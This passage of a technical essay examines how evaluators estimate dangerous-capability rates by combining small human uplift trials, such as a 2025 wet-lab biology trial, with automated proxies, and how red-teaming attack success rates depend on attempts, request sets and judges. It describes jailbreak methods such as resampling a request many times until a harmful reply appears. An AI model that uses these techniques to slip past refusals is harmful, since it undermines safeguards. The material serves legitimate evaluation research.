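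Without using a prior distribution, Chen and Lei move each category's observed rate toward the overall rate, then adjust it by a multiple of the difference between the category's predicted rate and the average prediction. They choose the size of the move and the multiple by minimising an estimate of total squared error, which they derive for binomial counts much as Stein did for normal data. The method needs at least two attempts in each category.

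If an evaluator used automated results as the predictions, a bias shared by every category would cancel out. The estimates, weighted by number of attempts, would also average exactly to the overall human success rate. Chen and Lei think this match matters when a regulator or court sees both the overall rate and the category estimates. They show that, under certain regularity conditions, the method has a lower average error than the observed category rates, but their optimality results are for large numbers of categories.

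### No method always beats the observed rate

These repairs give more sensible estimates, but no method can restore the guarantee that Green and Strawderman proved for normal data, because a count of successes has only finitely many possible values.

For a single success rate, the result comes from Johnson, in *On the Admissible Estimators for Certain Fixed Sample Binomial Problems* (1971). It applies to a fixed number n of independent attempts, squared error, and a true rate that could be anywhere from 0 to 1. Skibinsky and Rukhin (1989), in *Admissible Estimators of Binomial Probability and the Inverse Bayes Rule Map*, state it as follows. An estimator is admissible if and only if there are whole numbers r and s, with −1 ≤ r < s ≤ n + 1, such that it answers 0 for counts up to r, answers 1 for counts from s upward, and for each count x in between answers

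average of p^(x − r) (1 − p)^(s − x − 1) / average of p^(x − r − 1) (1 − p)^(s − x − 1)

Both averages use the same probability distribution for p, which must give some probability to values strictly between 0 and 1. The observed rate has this form because the ratio is exactly x/n when r = 0, s = n and the distribution is uniform.

The theorem excludes some estimators that look reasonable. With three attempts, for example, an estimator is inadmissible if it gives 1/4, 1/3, 2/3 and 3/4 for zero, one, two and three successes.

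A short argument shows why nothing dominates the observed rate. Suppose a rival estimator never has a higher MSE. If the true rate is 0, every attempt fails and the observed rate is exactly right, so the rival must also answer 0 when there are no successes. In the same way, it must answer 1 when every attempt succeeds. To deal with the other counts, average the MSE of each estimator over all true rates, giving a rate p a weight of 1/[p(1 − p)]. For a count of x, the answer that minimises this weighted error is x/n. A rival that gave any other answer would have a higher weighted average, which is impossible if its MSE is never higher. (The weights have an infinite total, but this causes no trouble because the two estimators agree at the counts where the infinity arises.)

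With normal data, no true mean makes the sample average certain to be correct, so this argument doesn't apply. It therefore doesn't rule out the James-Stein estimator, which improves on the sample averages when there are three or more means.

Even when independent categories are combined, no estimator dominates the observed rates in total squared error if the numbers of attempts are fixed and the true rates can be anywhere from 0 to 1. Gutmann gave the general result in a 1982 paper, *Stein's paradox is impossible in problems with finite sample space*, where the sample space is the set of possible outcomes. As Vassend and colleagues summarise the condition, shrinkage can dominate the direct estimates only when there are infinitely many possible values.

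For success rates, the proof extends the argument for one category. It starts with the cases where every true rate is 0 or 1, in which the rival must match the observed rates exactly. It then lets one rate vary while the others stay at 0 or 1. This is the single-rate problem again, so the rival must still match. Next it lets two rates vary, then three, until all of them do. At each stage, the earlier stages have shown that the rival must match whenever a varying category has no successes or no failures, and the weighted average shows the same for the remaining outcomes. Brown (1981), in *A Complete Class Theorem for Statistical Problems with Finite Sample Spaces*, developed this stepwise method for most estimation problems with finitely many outcomes.

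The argument also works if the evaluator weights errors in some categories more heavily than in others. Olkin and Sobel (1979), in *Admissible and Minimax Estimation for the Multinomial Distribution*, studied such weighted losses for several independent success rates.

McCormack and Hoff (2020), in *The Stein Effect for Fréchet Means*, prove that for measurements confined to a bounded range, a James-Stein estimator beats the direct estimates for every possible set of true values, once there are enough categories. This doesn't contradict Gutmann's earlier theorem, because they assume that the average variance is known and greater than zero. For success rates, that assumption rules out the cases in which every true rate is 0 or 1, where Gutmann's argument begins.

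### An automated proxy of unknown bias

The same limit applies to methods that use an automated test whose bias could be anything. Suppose a method combines the human count with an independent automated result and never has a higher MSE than the observed human rate. Since the bias is unrestricted, the automated test might have the same success rate whatever the human rate is, in which case its result contains no information about the human rate.

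Averaging the method's answers for each human count over all the automated results that might have occurred gives a new rule that depends only on the human count. Because squared error is convex, averaging out irrelevant variation cannot raise the MSE, a step that McCormack and Hoff prove for a much wider class of problems. The averaged rule is therefore never worse than the observed rate, so by the argument above it must equal the observed rate. If the original answers had varied with the automated results, averaging would have made the MSE strictly lower, and the averaged rule would have beaten the observed rate instead of equaling it. The original method must therefore have ignored the proxy.

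Any method that uses results from an automated test must therefore do worse than simple counting for some combination of true rate and bias. An evaluator can avoid this only by ruling out a whole range of combinations. Excluding a true rate of exactly 0 is not enough, because the MSE changes smoothly with the rate. *Improving on the MLE of p for a Binomial(n,p)*, for example, finds estimators that dominate the observed rate when the true rate is known to be around one half, but few evaluators could assume that about a dangerous capability.

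In practice, borrowing from the proxy can still help over a wide range of true rates. With 20 attempts and a proxy of 5%, an equal-weight average of the proxy and the observed rate has a lower MSE than the observed rate alone for every true rate from about 1% to 21%. At a true rate of 5%, the MSE is 75% lower. At 0.5%, it is 2.3 times as high, but the increase is only about 3 squared percentage points. At 40%, it is 2.8 times as high, an increase of 216 squared points. So although the proof relies on true rates of 0 and 1, the failures near 0 hardly matter, and the serious losses occur when the true rate is high and the automated test has missed it.

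### Lower error, fewer alarms

Borrowing from the automated test can lead to worse decisions even when it reduces MSE. Suppose people succeed at a dangerous task 10% of the time, the automated test gives 2%, and the developer adds safeguards if the estimate is 8% or more. With 20 attempts, the human rate has a variance of 45 squared percentage points. An equally weighted average of the human and automated rates has a variance of 11.25 and a downward bias of 4 points. Its MSE is 11.25 + 16 = 27.25, which is 39% lower than the human rate's, but its expected value is 6%, below the developer's threshold.

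The human rate triggers the alarm if at least 2 attempts succeed, which happens 61% of the time. With 2 successes, the combined estimate is only 6%, so it triggers the alarm only if at least 3 attempts succeed, which happens 32% of the time. The combined estimate is more accurate, but a developer who relies on it misses the danger about two times in three.

MSE doesn't capture this because it is low whenever estimates stay close to 10% on average, even if they fall just below the alarm level. The combined estimate avoids the large errors of the human rate, which is sometimes 0% and sometimes 20%. But a combined estimate of 6% leads to the wrong decision, even though it is closer to 10% than a human rate of 20%, which would have led to the right one.

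If the proxy is right, the lower estimate reduces false alarms, from 6% of trials to under 1% at a true rate of 2%. An evaluator who reports only the change in MSE hides the tradeoff between fewer false alarms and more missed dangers.

The developer could simply move the alarm level. For a fixed proxy, the combined estimate rises with each success, so averaging only changes how many successes trigger the alarm. If the developer lowers the level from 8% to 6%, two successes are enough again, and the decisions are the same as with the human rate alone. The developer also keeps the more accurate estimate. When proxies differ between categories, the number of successes needed differs too. At the original level of 8%, a category with a proxy of 14% would trigger the alarm after one success. This is useful if the automated test ranks the categories correctly, but harmful if its rate for the most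 dangerous category is too low.

### When a missed danger costs more

Squared error penalises underestimates and overestimates of the same size equally. An evaluator who is more concerned about missed dangers than false alarms can instead use an asymmetric loss, which penalises underestimates more. This requires a probability distribution for the true rate, not just a single estimate.

With a proxy of 2% and K = 20, the beta-binomial model gives the same estimates as the half-and-half average. After two successes the estimate is 6%, with a 25% probability that the true rate exceeds 8%. The developer should then add safeguards if a missed danger is more than about three times as bad as a false alarm. After one success that probability falls to 8%, and a missed danger would have to be about 12 times as bad to justify safeguards. These probabilities depend on K, so an evaluator who trusts the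 proxy too much will still underestimate the danger.

The same reasoning applies to the reported figure. If each point of underestimation is three times as bad as a point of overestimation, the best single estimate is the 75th percentile of the distribution. After two successes, that estimate is 8%, while the average is 6%.

A one-sided bound avoids having to weigh missed dangers against false alarms, but 20 attempts are too few for a strict one. Even with no successes, the exact 95% upper bound on the true rate is 14%, so no result could show that the rate is below 8%. That would take 36 attempts without a success. With an 80% upper bound, a model can pass, because the bound is 7.7% when there are no successes, but a single success triggers the alarm.

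Intervals that borrow from a proxy are shorter, but they can miss the true rate when it is far from the proxy's estimate. Lei and Si tested 95% Bayesian intervals with a prior centred on 50%. Coverage reached 95% only for true rates between about 25% and 75%. Averaged over all true rates, coverage was 81% with 5 observations and 88% with 50. A prior centred on a low automated result would shift the poor coverage to high true rates, which are the ones that matter here. Lei and Si also develop an alternative that uses the prior only to decide how to divide the permitted 5% of misses between the two ends of the interval. Its intervals cover the true rate more reliably but are wider than the Bayesian ones.

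The evaluator can also limit how far the proxy moves the estimate, as Efron and Morris did with limited translation. The next table compares several rules with the same 2% proxy and 8% alarm level.

| Rule | Successes needed for an alarm | Chance of alarm at a true rate of 10% | Chance of alarm at a true rate of 2% | MSE at a true rate of 10%, against human rate alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate alone | 2 | 61% | 6% | – |
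| Half-and-half average | 3 | 32% | 1% | 39% lower |
| Half-and-half, moving at most 2 points | 2 | 61% | 6% | 12% lower |
| Half-and-half, but never below the human rate | 2 | 61% | 6% | 5% lower |
| 80% upper bound from human data | 1 | 88% | 33% | – |

The 2-point cap restores the alarm and keeps about a third of the reduction in MSE. When the proxy is accurate, the cap loses little of that reduction. At a true rate of 2%, the capped average still has an MSE 58% below that of the human rate, compared with 75% without the cap. Allowing the proxy only to raise the estimate protects better against a proxy that is too low, but it makes the estimate too high on average even when the proxy is right.

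If the evaluator sets the cap as a multiple of the standard error, the standard error must come from smoothed variances. Otherwise a category with no successes would have a cap of zero, and the proxy could not raise the category's estimate. The evaluator should also fix the cap before the trial, because someone who had already seen two successes could decide whether the alarm went off by choosing the cap.

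## The 2025 wet-lab trial of novices with AI help

The largest public trial of AI help in a real biology laboratory had 153 participants, but only nine completed its main sequence of tasks. Cheaper measurements had suggested that AI models would help a great deal, but the trial's main result showed no benefit. An evaluator with both kinds of evidence would have had to decide how much to trust a precise proxy over a very noisy estimate from human participants.

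### How the trial worked

Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do in biology, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues published the results in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Laboratory studies before this trial had been small pilots, such as *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025).

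The researchers recruited people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave everyone four hours of training in using AI models. They then randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The developers' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were off.

Participants worked alone for up to 39 sessions of four hours each. They used low-risk materials to attempt five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers told them what to produce but not how, and let them try as often as they liked. The staff who scored the samples did not know which participants had used AI.

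The main outcome, registered in advance, was success at all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA) and virus production. The other two tasks were measuring small volumes accurately and quantifying RNA.

Twenty-five participants dropped out or missed more than four sessions. The main analysis kept them in their assigned groups and counted them as not completing the work. Attrition was almost equal between the groups, and 64 people in each met the attendance rule. Four people in the internet group admitted to occasionally using AI tools, but excluding them changed none of the conclusions.

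### Nine successes

The risk ratio in the table is the AI group's success rate divided by the internet group's, so a value above 1 means the AI group did better.

| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and AI | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Measuring small volumes | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
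| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA quantification | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

The interval for the core tasks is so wide that AI help could have cut the success rate by three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. One more success in the AI group would have moved the ratio from 0.79 to 0.99. The result is more informative in percentage points because both rates were low. The difference was −1.4 points, with an interval from −9.9 to 6.9.

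The researchers chose the sample size expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, but far fewer participants did. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Cell culture gave the clearest sign of a benefit. The AI group finished about six days sooner and succeeded more often, though the difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). Among the 128 participants who met the attendance rule, 80% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without it, a significant difference (p = 0.025). That comparison is weaker evidence, because people decided whether to keep attending after they knew which group they were in. The researchers also ran significance tests on several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests.

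### The trial's own use of shrinkage

Only nine people completed the core sequence, but the participants had 279 successes on the five individual tasks. Hong and colleagues used these to get a less noisy estimate. Their hierarchical model has this form:

log-odds of success = difficulty of the task + skill of the participant + effect of AI on that task

The model treats the five AI effects as draws from one distribution and shrinks each toward their average, much as the Fay-Herriot model does with towns. The analysis used no automated results.

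For the core sequence, the model gave a risk ratio of 1.32, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 2.35 and a 78% probability that the ratio is above 1. For a new task of the same general kind, it gave 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

These estimates are above 1, while the raw figure is below 1, because the AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. Multiplying the ratios for the three core tasks gives 1.25 × 0.85 × 1.54, or about 1.6. That would be the ratio for the whole sequence if success at each task were independent of success at the others. But then only 2.0% of the AI group and 1.2% of the internet group would have completed all three tasks. The actual rates were several times higher, because the same people tended to succeed repeatedly and because nobody could start virus production without first succeeding at cell culture. The model's skill term accounts for differences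 in ability, but the model does not represent the order of the tasks or the participants' freedom to choose which to attempt.

The model also assumes that AI helps about equally with all five tasks, which the data can neither confirm nor rule out. The five odds ratios range from 0.82 to 1.79, no wider a spread than sampling noise alone would usually produce. Hong and colleagues tested how well each version of the model predicted results left out of the fit. The version that pooled the tasks scored −309.0 and the one that treated them separately scored −310.8, where higher is better. Dropping the skill term lowered the score by more than 50 points, so the data strongly supported including that term but gave little support to pooling.

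Molecular cloning may really have differed from the other tasks. For cloning, the AI models often gave participants wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials, so the ratio of 0.85 could reflect poor advice as well as chance. Shrinkage pulls that estimate up toward the estimates for the other tasks, just as it pulled Clemente's batting average down toward those of weaker hitters.

The researchers added this analysis post hoc because so few people had completed the tasks. They fitted four models and selected the one that predicted best. The other three gave similar pooled estimates but differed on individual tasks. The estimate of 1.32 is therefore a reasonable reading of all the data, while 0.79 is the result of the test that the researchers had committed to.

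Active Site's public summary gives the raw success rates of 5% and 7%, then a "best estimate" that uplift lies between 0.69 and 2.4 times. That range matches the hierarchical model's interval of 0.69 to 2.35, while the raw interval is 0.24 to 2.62. Pooling raised the lower limit substantially but reduced the upper limit only slightly. It therefore did little to strengthen the case against a large uplift, which is the possibility a safety evaluator most wants to rule out.

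### What cheaper measurements suggested

The Virology Capabilities Test is a benchmark of practical troubleshooting questions. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3, one of the models available to the trial's participants, outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties. That score does not predict any particular uplift, because measuring uplift requires comparing novices who have a model with novices who don't.

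A second study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), measured uplift directly, but on computer-based tasks. It gave novices questions from eight biology benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without science backgrounds answered the written questions, alternating between working with AI models and working with only the internet. Another 47, who had science or engineering backgrounds and could program, worked on the coding problems. Each typically did one problem, under one of the two conditions.

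Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17% with AI, a risk ratio of about 3.4. The headline figure of 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) is an odds ratio.

The third source is a set of forecasts from *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, in which Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the trial's main result before it was known. The table compares each group's median forecasts with the outcome. Each ratio is one median divided by the other.

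| Source | Success without AI | Success with AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-based study | about 5% | about 17% | 3.4 |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Trial's planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

Every source overestimated the benefit of AI. The superforecasters' predictions were closest to the actual success rates and the virologists' were furthest, but the virologists' ratio was closest to the trial's. A source can therefore be a poor proxy for a success rate but a better one for uplift.

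### The size and direction of the proxy bias

Suppose an evaluator had used the computer-based study as a proxy and rounded its result to a fourfold uplift. That estimate would fairly clearly have been too high, but by an uncertain amount. It is about five times the trial's raw ratio of 0.79, and given the trial's interval, the true overstatement could be anywhere from 1.5 to 17 times. If the hierarchical model's 1.32 is nearer the truth, the overstatement was about threefold, with a range from 1.7 to 5.8.

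The answer also depends on how the evaluator uses the proxy result to predict laboratory results. A fourfold risk ratio cannot apply to cell culture, where 55% of the internet group succeeded without AI, because it would put the AI group's success rate above 100%. The odds ratio of 4.16 predicts that 84% of the AI group would succeed, compared with the actual 69%. For the core sequence, it predicts 23%, an uplift of 16 percentage points, far outside the trial's interval.

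The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. That is plausible, but the two studies also differed in their participants, base rates and definitions of success, so we cannot attribute the whole gap to hands-on skill.

Some of the bias arises before anyone enters a laboratory, because a benchmark that a model takes by itself doesn't measure how much performance is lost when a novice uses the model. In the computer-based study, novices with AI often did worse than the models alone. On a test of molecular biology, the best model scored 49% by itself, while novices with access to several models scored 25%. Zhang and colleagues think the novices were not getting the best answers the models could give. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph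 might have helped a model diagnose a failed experiment.

Uplift can also be smaller when people already have the relevant information. On one long virology problem, novices with AI scored 53% and those without it scored 58%. All of them had received the key scientific paper, which Zhang and colleagues suspect removed most of the advantage of having a model.

### Borrowing from a proxy that predicts fourfold uplift

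The reference estimator for a single rate can combine the trial's ratio with the proxy. Ratios are easier to handle as logarithms, because a halving and a doubling are then equal distances from no effect. The trial's published interval implies a standard error of about 0.61 on this scale. If the proxy has negligible noise, the calculation is

gap = log(4) − log(0.79) = 1.386 + 0.236 = 1.622

w = 0.61² / (0.61² + 1.622²) = 0.372 / 3.003 = 0.124

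combined log ratio = −0.236 + 0.124 × 1.622 = −0.035

The combined ratio is therefore about 0.97. The next table gives the results of the other methods for a single rate.

| Method | Borrowing weight | Combined ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Human trial alone | 0 | 0.79 |
| Test-then-pool, threshold 1.96 | 0 | 0.79 |
| Reference estimator | 0.12 | 0.97 |
| Clipped shrinkage | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| Soft-thresholding, threshold 0.7 | 0.26 | 1.21 |
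| Soft-thresholding, threshold 1.96 | 0.74 | 2.61 |
| Precision weighting | 1.00 | 4.00 |

If the evaluator includes the sampling error of the computer-based study, precision weighting gives that study a weight of 0.86 and produces a combined ratio of 3.2. The combined estimate would then suggest a threefold uplift, even though the AI group did slightly worse in the wet-lab trial.

The reference estimator gives almost the same answer for any of the proxies. With the forecasters' ratio of 2.3, the weight doubles to 0.25, but the gap is smaller and the combined ratio is 1.03. With the virologists' ratio of 1.3, the combined ratio is 1.07. No proxy could give a higher ratio here, because the estimator never moves a result by more than half a standard error. The trial's pooling across tasks moved the ratio much further, to 1.32, using only human data.

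Whether the move to 0.97 is an improvement depends on the proxy's true bias. The observed gap is 2.7 standard errors. If the true bias is that large, the reference estimator is almost at its worst, with an MSE 25% higher than that of the trial alone. The estimator helps only if the bias is below about 1.5 standard errors, which here means the proxy overstates uplift by less than a factor of 2.5. An evaluator who doubts that a computer-based test is that accurate should leave the test out of the estimate.

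These figures are approximate because the method assumes normal errors and the ratio is based on only nine successes. Calculating the standard error from the counts gives 0.65, which makes the combined ratio 0.99. Including the proxy shifts the estimate no more than one extra success in the trial would have. The trial's own interval, from 0.24 to 2.62, is still the safest way to state the uncertainty.

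### Whether newer models have the same bias

The correction that suits a mid-2025 proxy may be wrong for later models. The best evidence is in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), for which the research groups SecureBio and RAND analyzed the participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the AI models.

They focused on the planning stage of molecular cloning, in which participants chose materials and a method before doing any laboratory work. Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 requested materials. The original analysis recorded 56 of them as requesting the right ones, and 12 of those 56 (21%) went on to succeed. This made hands-on work look like the main obstacle.

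But many of the 56 had requested wrong materials along with the right ones. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination of materials in their final attempt, and another four chose the right materials but the wrong method. That left 29 people with a plan that could have worked, so the success rate at the hands-on stage may have been as high as 41%.

Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that bad advice from the models explains part of the trial's low uplift. They report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written questions better. If all 60 people had started with a workable plan and 41% had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task, and the ratio for cloning would have been about 1.8 instead of 0.85. That ratio is optimistic because the people who chose correctly in 2025 may also have been better at laboratory work.

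The proxy bias could therefore have shrunk. An evaluator who divides every new computer-based result by five, to correct for the 2025 gap, would turn a fourfold uplift into an estimated laboratory ratio of 0.8. If better advice has raised the true laboratory ratio to 2, the evaluator would miss a real danger.

The forecasters expected slower change. After learning the trial's results, they predicted that 7% of an AI group would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. But the low result had just surprised them, and they did not have the analysis of the models' mistakes. Only another trial can settle the question, and in November 2026 Rodriguez and colleagues still described a trial with more advanced models as a future study.

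### Uplift trials since 2025

Developers have mostly relied on other kinds of evidence. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* listed a human uplift trial of bioweapons risk for only one of seven leading developers, Anthropic. In that trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a weapon. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

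Some 2026 system cards include both human trials and automated evaluations. Anthropic's February card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists automated virology tasks and a biology uplift trial as separate items, and the April card for Mythos Preview describes the trial with 28 biologists. A search of 2026 uplift trials and system cards found none that formally combines human and automated results in one estimate.

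According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, Anthropic already treats several models as able to give significant help with known chemical or biological weapons to people with basic technical training. It now assesses whether a model can replace or greatly speed up expert researchers. The review urges the company to expand its evaluations with human participants. Trials with experts will probably be smaller than the 2025 trial because experts are harder to recruit, so evaluators will be more tempted to rely on automated results.

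Better proxies could reduce the problem. *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* describes a benchmark of 100 routine laboratory tasks that OpenAI released in November 2026. It uses raw experimental data, including ambiguous images and failed experiments, because tests built from published figures may miss the difficulty of everyday work. This should bring the proxy closer to real laboratory work, but the benchmark still tests the model without a novice.

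AI predictions can also make a trial more precise. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Lowe, Sales and Gagnon-Bartsch, 2026) uses a language model to turn text about each participant into numbers or to predict each participant's outcome. Because treatment is assigned at random, adjusting for these predictions doesn't add bias, even if they are poor. In three case studies, most of the gain in precision came from turning text into numbers. The method would help an uplift trial only to the extent that an analyst can predict who will succeed, which is hard when about 6% of participants do.

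METR's account of the 2025 trial proposes running large trials about twice a year to check the benchmarks that developers use between them. Most of the cost is fixed, so adding another model to a trial would be fairly cheap. Each trial would also add a pair of human and automated results, and evaluators could use these pairs to learn how the proxy's bias varies. At two trials a year with one model each, five pairs would take two and a half years, and the bias might have changed by then. Testing several models in each trial would produce pairs faster, but models compared with the same internet-only group would share that group's chance errors.

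## Attack success rates: where the automated proxy's bias comes from

The gap between the computer-based study and the wet-lab trial had several possible causes that nobody could fully separate. In automated red-teaming, where the proxy is usually an attack success rate, researchers can change one part of a test at a time and measure how much the rate changes. The rate depends on which harmful requests the testers use, how many attempts they allow for each, how they combine those attempts into one result, and how they judge the responses. A difference from the human trial in any of these can add to the proxy's bias.

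### When two rates measure the same quantity

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. To define that probability, an evaluator must state what counts as success, what population of requests the test represents, and what the attacker can do, including how many tries they get. Two rates are comparable if it makes sense to compare their underlying probabilities and each test measures its probability accurately. For example, it doesn't make sense to compare two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one, because the time periods differ.

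A published comparison of two attack methods reported success rates of 89% and 31% on the same model, but the two rates were measured differently. For the method that scored 89%, the researchers collected 392 responses to each request and in effect counted a success if any of them was harmful. For the other method, they collected one response to each request. If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful response in 392 is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. The comparison therefore doesn't show which method works better per attempt.

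Simply repeating a request can work about as well as an elaborate attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of 160 unaltered requests to one model 50 times, with highly random sampling, and got at least one harmful response to 83% of them. In an earlier study that used the same requests but a different judge, the best of 17 attack methods had reached 88% on that model.

The choice of unit matters just as much in data from real users. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) reports that on Crucible, a public platform where people practise attacking AI systems, 1.97% of individual queries succeeded, but users eventually solved 48.79% of the challenges they tried.

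An evaluator can't convert a success rate per attempt into a success rate per request without knowing how the chance of success varies between requests. Suppose one test has ten requests that each succeed on 2% of attempts, and a second has one request that succeeds on 20% of attempts and nine that never succeed. Both tests have a 2% success rate per attempt. With 50 attempts at each request, the expected share of requests with at least one success is 64% in the first test and 10% in the second.

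Changing the number of attempts can reverse the ranking of two attacks. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared two attacks on 50 requests. The first could use up to 25 responses per request and succeeded on 64%, while the second used a single response and succeeded on 32%. When both could use up to five, the first attack's rate fell to 16% and the second's rose to 66%. The new limit also changed how the first attack searched for a successful prompt, so the number of attempts may not explain the whole reversal.

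### More runs do not remove the mismatch

Suppose participants in a human trial get one attempt each and the true success rate is 2%. An automated test uses equally hard requests but allows 50 attempts at each, so its expected rate is 64% and its bias is 62 points. Increasing the number of requests from 10,000 to a million would cut the automated rate's standard error from about 0.5 points to 0.05, but the bias would still be 62 points.

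Rerunning a test may not reveal the problem either. Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, studied a benchmark of 400 attacks on AI agents, which are models that can use software tools. Repeating a run with the same settings on the same server gave identical results in every case. But when they reversed the order in which the benchmark listed the agent's tools, a detail that safety claims don't normally mention, the attack success rate for one model rose from 29.5% to 48.2%.

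### Which requests the test contains

Some requests in red-teaming benchmarks are not harmful, so a high attack success rate on them is little evidence of danger. The 160 requests that Chouldechova and colleagues reused from an earlier study were meant to break AI providers' usage rules, yet the models in that study complied with 31% to 52% of them without any attack. One request asked how adult content creators manage their online presence. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break the rules for only one of the ten requests about political activities, while seven were borderline and two were acceptable.

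Benchmarks are rarely designed to make requests equally difficult across harm types. Requests about one type may be easy to refuse while those about another are ambiguous, so a difference between their automated attack success rates may come from the requests rather than the model. The proxy's bias then differs between harm types even if testers treat them all the same way.

Mulla and colleagues found success rates of 47.6% for manual attackers and 69.5% for automated ones, and the gap varied by challenge.

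### Eight judges, the same responses

The judge is the person, program or model that decides whether a response counts as a success. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five developed their own definition of harm. Twenty-three gave no definition, and most of the others took one from earlier work or left the definition to the judging model.

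They then ran eight judges from those papers on the same 1,040 responses, which came from one attack on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, with 520 requests each. One of the researchers also labelled every response by hand. By these labels, the attack succeeded on 4.2% of requests for Llama-2 and 5.0% for Llama-3. The judges' rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. All eight judges agreed on 928 responses, so the differences in their rates came entirely from the other 112.

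The measured success rate also depended on the cutoff. One judge scored harm from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 or more as successes gave a rate of 4.6%, while counting only scores of 5 gave 1.3%.

Two automated judges ranked Llama-2 and Llama-3 in opposite orders. The HarmBench classifier, a model trained to recognise harmful responses, made Llama-3 look safer, with an attack success rate of 1.9% compared with 4.4% for Llama-2. OpenAI's moderation tool made Llama-3 look more dangerous, at 7.7% compared with 3.5%. Only the moderation tool's difference remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests. The human labels showed little difference between the models.

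The error counts explain the reversal. The HarmBench classifier caught 17 of the 22 labelled successes for Llama-2 but only 10 of the 26 for Llama-3. Most of the Llama-3 successes it missed were answers to requests for misinformation, such as fake news. OpenAI's tool flagged 34 Llama-3 responses that the human labels did not count as successes, and 32 of them contained refusal phrases. The tool scores only the response, not the request, and it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs.

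Some disagreements between judges are about what counts as a successful attack. When asked for fake news, Llama-3 once wrote an absurd story about pirates, which two judges flagged for violence and two others treated as parody. If a judge's definition of success differs from the human trial's, the proxy will be biased even if the judge applies its own definition without error.

Nguyen and colleagues found a much larger gap. For one family of attacks, a judge that only looked for refusal phrases counted 96.0% of 150 cases as successes, while a language model with detailed scoring instructions counted 2.7%. They inspected 50 of the responses and found that 31 translated the request instead of answering it.

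### How false positives swamp a rare behaviour

A judge's sensitivity is the share of real successes that it counts, and its false-positive rate is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected result:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Suppose the true attack success rate is 2%, and the automated judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%. Among 1,000 responses, 20 are real successes, and the judge counts 18 of them. It also counts 49 of the 980 failures as successes. The observed rate is 6.7%, more than three times the true rate, and 73% of the reported successes are false. If a developer eliminated the behaviour, the observed rate would still be 5%.

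Some judges are much worse than this. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, estimate that simple pattern-matching judges have a sensitivity of roughly 90% and a false-positive rate of roughly 30%. If 5% of attacks really succeeded, such a judge would report a success rate of 33%, and six of every seven reported successes would be false. In their calculation, having another judge check the positives raises the share of real successes among them from 14% to 57%, but only if the two judges make unrelated errors. Such pairs may be hard to find, because *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of safety judges with 6,642 human labels, found types of request on which nearly all the judges agreed with each other but not with people.

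False positives matter most when real successes are rare, while missed successes matter more when real successes are common. The next table shows this for six of the eight judges that Wan and colleagues compared. The error rates come from their counts of missed successes and false positives, and the last two columns assume that these rates stay the same as the true success rate changes.

| Judge | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Observed rate if the true rate is 2% | Observed rate if the true rate is 20% |
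|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal-phrase matching | 85% | 2.7% | 4.4% | 19.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 94% | 2.0% | 3.9% | 20.4% |
| HarmBench classifier | 56% | 0.6% | 1.7% | 11.7% |
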